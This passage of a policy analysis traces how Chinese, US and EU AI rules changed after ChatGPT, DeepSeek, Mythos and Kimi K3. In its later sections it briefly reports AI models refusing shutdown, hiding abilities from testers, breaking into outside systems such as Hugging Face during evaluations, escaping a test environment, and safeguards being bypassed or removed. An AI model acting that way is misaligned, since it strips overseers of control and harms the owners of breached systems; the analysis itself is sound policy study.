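| Accuracy of training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve those qualities |
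| False information | Prevent it | Increase transparency and reduce harmful falsehoods |
| Illegal output | Adjust the model within three months | No three-month deadline, and a choice of methods |
| Real-name checks | Providers must make users register their real identities | No such duty |
| Penalties | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | No fine of its own |
| Services from abroad | No separate article | The CAC can have other agencies block services that break Chinese rules |

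The change to the accuracy standard probably mattered a great deal, because language models make up facts and no developer could have guaranteed that everything in its training data and output was true. The exemption for research and in-house use was also a real concession, because it let a company build and use a model internally without asking the CAC.

Other cuts were smaller than they look. The China Project points out that developers still had to obtain their training data legally. The January 2023 regulation still required real-name registration for the services it covered. The final text dropped the fine but refers violations to existing laws, and the personal information law allows much larger fines.

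The final text was stricter than the draft in places. It added health to the grounds on which providers must prevent discrimination. China also added the article on foreign services, a control directed at rivals, to the same document that relaxed the duties of its own developers.

In practice, the security assessment remained demanding. According to *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan, 2026), developers must register their models and test them before release. They ask each model thousands of questions on subjects such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination, and the model must answer at least 90 percent "correctly". Some companies waited several months for approval. Others gave up on generative AI and turned to industrial uses.

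These tests were mainly for censorship. Refusing to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen protests doesn't make a model safer in an engineer's sense, although the same system also screens for discrimination. In the terms used for other countries, the measures combined some domestic safety rules with strong state control over model releases. The softening reduced both, but China still had more of each than before ChatGPT.

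### Who wanted the changes

Chinese scholars discussed the April draft and published articles proposing specific amendments. Technology companies lobbied more quietly. Baidu had the most immediate interest because it had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie, a month before the draft. Singer and Sheehan call the resistance unprecedented for Chinese AI policy. The final text reflected many of the scholars' suggestions.

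The list of government bodies behind the regulation also grew. The CAC had issued the draft alone, but seven bodies signed the final text, in this order:

1. the CAC
2. the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy
3. the Ministry of Education
4. the Ministry of Science and Technology
5. the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
6. the Ministry of Public Security
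7. the National Radio and Television Administration

The order of the signatories matters because Chinese officials treat it as a sign of each body's influence, and because it can affect budgets and careers. The NDRC's place near the top suggests that officials responsible for growth had gained a say over a regulation that began with the censors. However, its signature doesn't show which clauses it changed, or whether it was worried about ChatGPT or unemployment.

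### Three checks on the ChatGPT effect

The July rules were looser than the April draft but stricter than the rules in November 2022, so whether regulation loosened after the shock depends on the starting point. The draft fits the confidence theory poorly, because the CAC wrote it when China had just discovered that it was behind. Singer and Sheehan's explanation is that regulators first followed their old habits. It seems at least as likely that ChatGPT alarmed the CAC because it might tell millions of people things the party didn't want them to hear, and alarmed the economic ministries because China was losing an industry.

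There is little evidence about the reasons officials gave for softening the draft. The measures' stated aims are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, which could describe almost any Chinese technology policy. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan came closer to the race argument in an article on the final text. Its title described failing to develop as the greatest threat to security. But she was not the decision-maker, and Singer and Sheehan quote no official saying that the CAC softened the draft because of ChatGPT.

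Other causes cannot be ruled out. The American chip controls came a month before ChatGPT. Protests against pandemic lockdowns broke out in November 2022, property investment fell by 10 percent that year, and the government was winding down its campaign against technology companies. Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies on July 12, 2023, to encourage them, and Jia and Wang note that the final measures came out the next day. Li addressed the whole internet industry, including companies that ChatGPT did not threaten, which suggests that economic weakness would have brought some relief even without ChatGPT.

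The accuracy standard was impossible to meet, so regulators who talked to engineers for three months might well have dropped it even if every leading AI company had been Chinese. ChatGPT almost certainly prompted China to write this regulation when it did, and it probably helped those who wanted a milder one. How much of the softening it caused is unclear.

### After DeepSeek

If confidence matters most, DeepSeek's success should have led to tighter rules. The quickest tightening applied to the company itself. Authorities in Zhejiang province reportedly began screening investors before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These restrictions fit the theory, since the company became worth guarding only after it succeeded. But their purpose was to keep people and secrets from foreigners, so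 they resemble export controls more than safety rules.

In March 2025, less than two months after R1, the CAC and other agencies adopted rules on labeling AI-generated content. From September 2025, providers had to add visible labels to this content and hidden ones to its metadata. The CAC had already published a draft in September 2024, when DeepSeek was still little known, and China had required some labels since January 2023. DeepSeek could have affected the final details at most, so the timing gives the theory little support.

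Later measures also have other explanations. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) reports that Chinese carmakers had expected approval for certain self-driving systems in 2025, but regulators slowed down after a March crash killed three university students in a Xiaomi car using its assisted-driving mode. In December 2025 China proposed rules to protect children from chatbot content that encourages gambling or violence, according to a timeline by the German think tank MERICS. Sheehan adds that over the past two years regulation has expanded to cover psychological harm and job losses. These problems come with wide use of AI, regardless of which country leads.

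The AI Safety Governance Framework is more clearly connected to DeepSeek. TC260, a standards committee, publishes it under the CAC's guidance. It lists risks and suggests precautions but, unlike a regulation, does not bind companies. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version, from September 2025, added the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as effects on employment. It also introduced a scheme for grading risks.

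The committee wrote in the preface that AI breakthroughs had gone "beyond expectation", China Daily reported. It cited powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and efficient open models that anyone could deploy, and R1 was both. Official advice, at least, seems to have tightened after a domestic breakthrough, but the preface gave the technology's capabilities as the reason and did not present China's new strength as a reason to regulate. Official concern about losing control of AI also predated R1. The first version, in September 2024, had already warned that future AI might copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

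The comprehensive AI law is the strongest evidence against a simple return to control. In June 2023 China announced plans for such a law, and The China Project reported that a first draft was likely in late 2024. The government then put it off. Beijing said in May 2026 that it was speeding up the work, but Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026) reported on November 4 that China still had no national law devoted to AI. The law remained unfinished after nearly two years of greater confidence, and this inaction can be called a choice because the government had published a plan and let the date pass.

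China's rules therefore became broader after DeepSeek, but not mainly because of it, and no crackdown like that of 2020 to 2022 followed. Singer and Sheehan can attribute this restraint to the weak economy, which they had pointed to in advance. But their theory can then fit almost any outcome of the fourth period, since they could attribute tighter rules to confidence and a lack of tightening to the economy. A better test would need a period in which confidence and the economy were both strong or both weak, which 2026 did not provide.

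### Mythos, Kimi K3 and calls for a slowdown

In 2026 Chinese leaders had reasons to feel both behind and ahead. Anthropic's Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and Sheehan wrote in June that American companies had regained some of their advantage. The next month the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, says Kimi K3 was the largest open model in the world, with 2.8 trillion parameters. It discusses the model under a heading about building a foundation for governance through "strength at home". That is close to the link Singer and Sheehan describe, though the article is more about China's role in writing international rules than about its treatment of Chinese companies.

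After Mythos, a senior Chinese official explicitly responded to a rival's models by asking for more protection, which does not fit the theory that countries loosen their rules when they feel behind. On September 13 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned in an article that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and he called for stronger AI security across the board. A security minister is likely to recommend more security whatever happens, so his article is weak evidence of what the economic ministries wanted.

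China was already tightening its guidance on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the CAC and other agencies told developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behavior by agents, and said users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. In the same speech he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*), a familiar Chinese complaint about American technology restrictions.

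TC260 published the third version of the risk framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on September 14. It names innovation as the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try new products under supervision with some room for mistakes. It also warns that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating rate, and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. A new appendix covers the risks of agents. The framework also reflects competition with the United States by listing foreign export controls as a risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software.

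Recent incidents are a simpler explanation for the stronger warnings than confidence or fear of falling behind. The framework describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers, or broke into outside systems to improve their test scores. The last of these matches an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The following month, the Chinese model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

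Two days before the framework came out, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad (Stan, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the warning fearmongering (The News International, *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call*, 2026), and Global Times called it a "Cold War" tactic.

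The foreign ministry's response is weak evidence of whether Beijing would accept a slowdown, because Amodei had tied his proposal to a plan for keeping China behind. Few governments would welcome such a plan against their own country, whatever their views on safety. On the day the ministry responded, TC260 published its own warning about self-improving AI. After Xi and President Trump met in Washington later that month, the two countries announced a dialogue on AI risks and a system for notifying each other of AI incidents, though it is unclear how far either has progressed.

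In October the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a further push on the "AI Plus" program, which promotes AI throughout the economy. Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026) reports that the council also asked for stronger risk assessment and different measures for different industries. The balance between promoting AI and controlling its risks was similar to that in the 2023 measures, even after a year in which both sides had produced impressive models.

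Prominent Chinese experts again rejected a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong on December 2. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI (Kanchwala, 2026, *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*). Despite that title, the speakers were advisers and academics, not members of the government. Gao also wanted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute, asked for mandatory incident reporting and cited civil aviation, where strict safety rules and innovation coexist. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University cautioned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it. The speakers opposed slowing the whole field, but Gao's and Gong's proposals would add rules.

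### Catching up under heavy regulation

Sheehan pointed out in June 2026 that China had largely caught up with the United States in AI over the previous four years, while under the most extensive and burdensome AI regulation in the world. He was responding to the argument that stricter American rules would hurt the United States in its AI race with China. By his count, China had more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations. When the 2023 measures took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind American ones and the gap looked likely to grow.

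Sheehan does not claim that regulation caused the catch-up. He gives more weight to China's supply of AI researchers and the engineering resources of large companies such as Alibaba. American companies' greater access to money and computing power helps explain why they regained ground over the past year. But he thinks China's approach to regulation limited the damage. The CAC issued narrow rules quickly, left many details to technical standards that companies helped write, and learned from meeting developers regularly. It registered 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Because the measures applied for only four and a half months of 2023, the monthly rate rose from about 14 to about 20.

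The Chinese record is strong evidence against the claim that any serious regulation makes a country lose the AI race. It is weaker evidence about rules that would require safety tests during development or limit how fast companies train new models, because the 2023 measures apply to services for the public and exempt research, so developers could train and improve models before seeking approval. China might have caught up sooner without the censorship tests, but comparisons with other countries can't settle this because none combined China's talent and market with lighter rules.

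## United States AI policy after DeepSeek and Kimi K3

The US government began by removing AI rules, while Chinese regulators kept adding them as Chinese companies caught up. It revoked its main AI safety order on January 20, 2025, the day that DeepSeek released R1. The rollback was probably not a response to that release, because DeepSeek did not become a political issue until a week later. The biggest change in federal policy came in 2026, after a breakthrough by an American company.

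### The rollback and the market fall

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, mostly instructed federal agencies. It placed only two main kinds of requirement on companies, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. Developers of the largest models had to report their training plans and safety test results to the government, and cloud companies were to report foreign customers who trained such models.

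| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump promises at a rally in Iowa to cancel Biden's order |
| July 2024 | The Republican platform repeats the promise |
| December 26, 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3, the model underlying R1 |
| January 20, 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1; Trump takes office and revokes the order |
| January 23, 2025 | Trump signs a replacement order on American leadership in AI |
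| January 27, 2025 | American share prices fall because of DeepSeek |

Trump promised to revoke the order in 2023, more than a year before R1 came out. His campaign's stated reason, quoted by the Center for American Progress, was that the order "hinders AI Innovation". Some specialists noticed V3 in December 2024, but that was also too late to have prompted the promise.

DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time, and anyone could download it. The company's chatbot app then rose to the top of American download charts. On January 27, investors wiped more than $1 trillion off US stocks (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). They suddenly doubted that AI companies needed to spend so much on chips. DeepSeek had put its training cost at less than $6 million, though this figure excluded earlier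 research and experiments.

Trump called DeepSeek's rise "a wake-up call for our industries". His AI adviser, David Sacks, claimed it proved that Trump was right to rescind Biden's rules, because they had held American companies back while China imposed nothing similar. As Meyer points out, China had adopted extensive safety rules for AI companies. Trump had also rescinded Biden's rules a week before Sacks defended the decision, and had promised to do so long before that. DeepSeek's rise therefore didn't cause the decision, though the speeches from late January could suggest that it did.

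The new administration had neither published draft safety rules of its own nor promised to write any, so there was no plan that DeepSeek could have led it to abandon.

### What Washington did in 2025

The quickest measures dealt with DeepSeek itself. Within days the Navy told its personnel not to use the app, and NASA blocked it. Texas banned it from state government devices on January 31, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Officials named DeepSeek and gave the specific reason that the company stores users' data in China. These bans pass the three checks better than anything else in American AI policy that year, although many states already had a TikTok ban they could copy. The bans are rival-directed controls and require nothing of American developers.

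Federal officials also kept loosening domestic rules, or trying to, and often mentioned China, but the link to DeepSeek is much weaker here. On February 11, Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He was mainly criticizing European regulation of American companies, and the speech did not change any rules.

In April the Department of Transportation announced a framework for automated vehicles, which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy explained by saying that the United States was in a race with China. The department relaxed the rules on reporting less serious crashes. It also extended a program that exempts some automated vehicles from federal safety standards to American-made vehicles; the program had previously covered only imports. Duffy's statement satisfies the second check. But a Chinese chatbot is poor evidence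 about which country leads in self-driving cars, and there was pressure for exemptions before DeepSeek. Carmakers had wanted easier exemptions for years, and regulators under Biden had proposed a different exemption program days before Trump took office.

The defeat of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws shows that the race argument does not always persuade Congress. After the House passed a ten-year version in May, Senate negotiators tried to shorten it to five years, but their compromise failed. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general had wanted to keep their power to protect children and consumers. The vote overstates the opposition, because some supporters voted for removal once they knew they had lost.

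The administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23. Trump had commissioned it before the market fell. His January 23 order gave officials 180 days to write it, according to PRIA's *U.S. Ditches AI Rules to Stay Ahead in Tech Race* (2025). At the launch he promised "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence," CIO Dive reported. Some of the plan's more than 90 federal actions would loosen regulation, for example by having agencies consider a state's AI rules when they hand out money. Others could lead to tighter regulation, such as asking the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, which the government would need to do before it could control their release.

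On December 11, 2025, Trump tried again to preempt state AI laws, this time by executive order. A president can't cancel state laws this way, so he told the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws his officials considered too burdensome. By June 2026 the department had intervened in a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Congress had again declined to block state laws soon before the order, which explains its timing better than the DeepSeek shock almost 11 months earlier, although the order does mention a race with adversaries.

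### California and New York

The laws that Trump wanted to block included California's SB 53, the first state law on the safety of frontier models, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation.

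DeepSeek did not cause this tightening. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024 and then asked a group of experts for advice. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, before DeepSeek released R1. The law requires less of developers than the vetoed bill, which would have required them to be able to shut a model down, but California had no comparable law before it.

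New York's legislature passed its own frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, about a week after Trump's order, once legislators had agreed to bring it closer to California's law. One clause in the June version may reflect DeepSeek's influence. It covered models made by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one, if the computing cost more than $5 million. OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, and DeepSeek's reported training cost was just above that amount. If the clause was a response to DeepSeek, a competitor's breakthrough slightly widened the bill's coverage.

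### Mythos and the canceled order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company did not make it generally available. Anthropic said it had found thousands of vulnerabilities (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Scripps News reported that banks and other institutions grew worried about what such models could do to the software they depend on. This American breakthrough is a useful comparison with DeepSeek because it gave officials reason to fear what the technology could do, but no reason to think that China had overtaken the United States.

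US officials responded with a plan to test models before release. CAISI already had agreements with leading developers to do this. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft order that would have extended the arrangement. The National Security Agency (NSA) would have set a classified threshold for dangerous hacking ability. A developer whose model crossed that threshold could have given the government access for up to 90 days before other trusted partners received the model. Participation would have been voluntary, and the draft expressly stated that it did not authorize a licensing system.

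The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to the signing of an executive order on May 21, then called it off about three hours before. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also quotes him as saying that the country had "a very substantial lead" and that the order "could have been a blocker". Sheehan observed that opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China. In this case, that concern stopped a voluntary program.

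In January 2025, Sacks used China's progress as an argument against safety rules. Sixteen months later, Trump used America's lead as an argument against them. The basic race model predicts the opposite of Trump's position, because a developer with a wide lead can take more precautions. The two arguments are compatible if any lead is fragile, but then safety rules would be too risky for as long as a serious rival existed. A change in the rival's position can't explain the advice against safety rules, because that advice is the same whether the rival is catching up or behind.

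Trump may also have had simpler reasons for the cancellation. He spoke with Sacks, Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in the day before it, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). One of its sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed, and Steve Bannon and more than 60 other allies of Trump's movement had asked for mandatory tests, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein.

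Twelve days later, on June 2, Trump signed a nearly identical order. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, found one notable change to the testing program, a cut in the period of government access from 90 days to 30. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, still attributes American leadership to a refusal to overregulate and rules out mandatory licensing. The United States kept its lead during those twelve days, so the lead did not prevent Trump from signing. At most, concern about the lead helped shorten the access period, which had worried people in the industry because participating companies would release their models later than companies that stayed out.

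### Two models off the market

On June 12, ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power, export controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export license before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's most powerful models. The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

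Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find, and that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

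The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes two legal grounds for the letter, a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and the risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, and under its published opinions since 2009, remote use of software had not counted as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the department's powers.

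The government let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on June 26. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable on June 30 (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fable was back online worldwide by July 1 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

OpenAI had meanwhile released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress and *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, both concluded that the voluntary program had become a licensing system in practice. The Center for American Progress also considers Biden's requirements small by comparison. If so, the administration that had revoked Biden's order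 because it hindered innovation now had more power over the most capable models than that order had provided. But the new power concerned hacking and other security risks, and no public standard governed its use.

This was state control of release, although the government used a law designed for controls on rivals. Part of the legal justification was that China might steal or use the technology, which did not require anyone to believe that China was ahead. Mayer Brown points out that the license requirement covered every foreign person, including those from allied countries, which is hard to explain by rivalry with China and Russia alone.

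A political feud is another possible cause. The Defense Department had been fighting Anthropic since February over how the military could use its models, and had tried to label the company a supply chain risk. In Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, one commentator suspects that officials wanted to punish Anthropic and were not seriously frightened of Fable. The request to OpenAI, which had no such feud, suggests that real security worries also played a part. OpenAI's willingness to comply is weaker evidence of this, since it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

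### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and priced it far below comparable American models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. It made the model's weights available for download on July 27 (Feng 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Independent rankings collected by Lawfare placed K3 first, second or third, depending on the test. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the best proprietary models.

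Kimi K3 unsettled financial markets, as DeepSeek had, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). Officials reacted within days. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable through covert distillation, and that Bessent warned of possible sanctions. Kratsios also said Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026).

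These statements establish that the government felt K3 as a shock. They don't show that the idea of restricting Chinese models came from K3. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) found that officials had considered four measures in 2025:

- Commerce could put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would effectively cut off American access without a license.
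- Security agencies could publish an advisory that would discourage companies from using Chinese models.
- The president could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- Commerce could restrict Chinese open-weight models under its powers over supply chains.

Officials who opposed regulation blocked all four. Some of them had left by July 2026, and Axios lists their departure, K3 and new fears about cybersecurity among the reasons the idea revived. Kratsios had been complaining about distillation since April (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). In June, before K3, an interagency panel had approved putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms on the blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that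 the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing.

The US administration held back again after Kimi K3. Senior officials spent weeks discussing sanctions, blacklisting and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open-weight models, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. OpenAI and Anthropic wanted restrictions, while Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta defended open models. The administration shelved the harsher options for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive. Xi Jinping's planned visit in September was another reason to wait.

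In early September, Congress also advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). K3 revived proposals for rival-directed controls, but the main results over the summer were accusations, threats and support for domestic competitors. American companies that wanted cheap Chinese models were an obstacle to a ban. Chip export controls did not face this obstacle in the same way, because the main customers were Chinese companies.

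### Did K3 change the rules for American developers?

If a rival's breakthrough loosens safety rules, K3 should have led the government to ease its new control over American models. But the administration restored Anthropic's models and cleared GPT-5.6, the two best examples of easing, before Moonshot announced K3, so neither was a response to the announcement.

The voluntary testing framework is harder to interpret. The June order gave agencies 60 days to write it, and they finished in early August, a few weeks after K3. The White House did not publish the framework, but according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the text expressly does not restrict open models after release. That could be a response to K3, since officials wanted American open models to compete with it, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear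 a few dominant companies with closed models more than Chinese competition.

However, the 2025 Action Plan had already supported open-weight models, and the order never called for restrictions on models after release. Without an earlier draft of the framework, we cannot tell whether officials removed anything because of K3. The framework's timing is not evidence of K3's influence, because Trump had set the deadline in June.

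K3 didn't lead to stricter rules for American developers either. Just Security proposed making market access for every model, American or Chinese, depend on safety tests, but the government adopted nothing of this kind. One reason may be that K3 was less alarming than Mythos in hacking, the area that worried officials most. On July 23 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute reported that K3's hacking ability was significantly below that of other frontier models.

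Mythos, the domestic model, led to testing and control over releases, while K3, the foreign one, did not. But Mythos was also more dangerous, so the comparison does not show that officials react less to foreign models in general.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the September accord

In the same month, OpenAI agents undergoing an evaluation broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the break-in within about a week of K3's announcement, so later measures could be a response to either event or to both. The best way to tell is to look at what each measure would have prevented.

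Sanctions on Moonshot would not have stopped an American company's agents from escaping a test, and stricter containment at OpenAI would not have slowed K3. The break-in may have weakened the case for banning Chinese open models as a special danger to computer networks, because one of them helped protect an American company from an American model. According to *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026), Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, from the Beijing company Zhipu, to help defend itself.

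Anthropic then reported four cases in which its models had entered outside systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. Even so, when reporters asked Trump on September 13 whether the industry should slow down or face tighter regulation, he said the United States was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way. House Speaker Mike Johnson also warned that day against losing the American lead, though both men said some guardrails were necessary. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, relays these remarks from Reuters and Axios.

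Sixteen days later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to four layers of protection, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Controls inside each company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
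2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and oversees the repairs.

The accord also commits companies to making sure their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects this wording to the disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The disclosed incidents therefore explain that commitment much better than K3 does, since K3 played no part in them.

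The accord is broader than the June order because it covers how models behave inside a company as well as what they can do for hackers. But it has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The Biden administration also started with voluntary commitments, in July 2023, and three months later issued the order that Trump revoked. The accord also leaves room for binding rules, since it suggests that turning its measures into law may eventually make sense.

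### The House report on Chinese models

On November 20 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They had started their investigation in April, three months before K3, so K3 can't have prompted it. Their foreword compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to replace (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

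The report contains 12 recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. They also want an American open-weight initiative, systematic tests of Chinese models, and a component list showing which models a product contains. These measures would place some burdens on American companies, mainly those that use Chinese models.

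The chairs also describe a foreign model closer to Mythos than K3 was. In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete hacking tools at a level comparable to Mythos, and the chairs added that users could remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The government took Mythos 5 off the market with a letter to one American company, but it has no similar way to withdraw Zhipu's model from people who have already downloaded it. This helps explain why the chairs concentrate on who may use Chinese models and on strengthening American defenses.

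## European and other Asian AI rules after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

American and Chinese companies have mostly led AI development, so fear of falling behind should be strong in the European Union, Britain, Japan and South Korea. Yet ChatGPT led the EU to tighten its planned AI law. Pressure to loosen the law came later, first from governments with AI start-ups to protect and then from a wider campaign to cut European regulation. In all these places, DeepSeek's clearest effect was on who was allowed to use it.

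### How ChatGPT tightened the AI Act

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then had to agree on a text. The proposal mainly regulated uses of AI, with the strictest duties for "high-risk" ones such as hiring and credit scoring. Reuters journalists Coulter and Mukherjee report in *Behind EU lawmakers’ challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI* that the 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once.

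The Council's position shows what governments wanted before ChatGPT came out. Ministers adopted it on December 6, 2022, but the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) records that ambassadors had unanimously approved the text on November 18, twelve days before ChatGPT's release. It would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can serve many purposes, but only after the Commission had studied the effects and written a separate act explaining how.

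In February 2023 Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, told Reuters that generative AI was "not going to be covered" in depth. By April, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*, ChatGPT and similar systems had led members to rethink the draft and postpone a committee vote. A small group worked out rules for foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks) in 11 days. Parliament approved the draft on June 14 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Act* page.

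The table compares the Council's position with Article 28b of the European Parliament's text and with the final duties in the European Commission's *Article 53* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*.

| Subject | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the duties appear | In a later act by the Commission | In the law | In the law, with codes of practice as one way to comply |
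| Reducing risks | Some high-risk requirements, adapted later | All foundation models | Only models with "systemic risk", mainly the most capable |
| Testing | Left to the later act | Extensive testing of all foundation models, with independent experts as one method | Evaluation and adversarial testing of systemic-risk models |
| Training data | Left to the later act | Checks for bias and suitability, and a summary of copyrighted data for generative models | A copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
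| Open-source models | Left to the later act | Same duties as other models | No documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk |

ChatGPT's effect on Parliament easily passes the first two checks, because Tudorache changed his mind within about two months and lawmakers named ChatGPT as a reason. The third is less certain, because governments had started adding general-purpose AI to the law in 2022. Some rules would probably have come without ChatGPT, but they would have come later and been vaguer.

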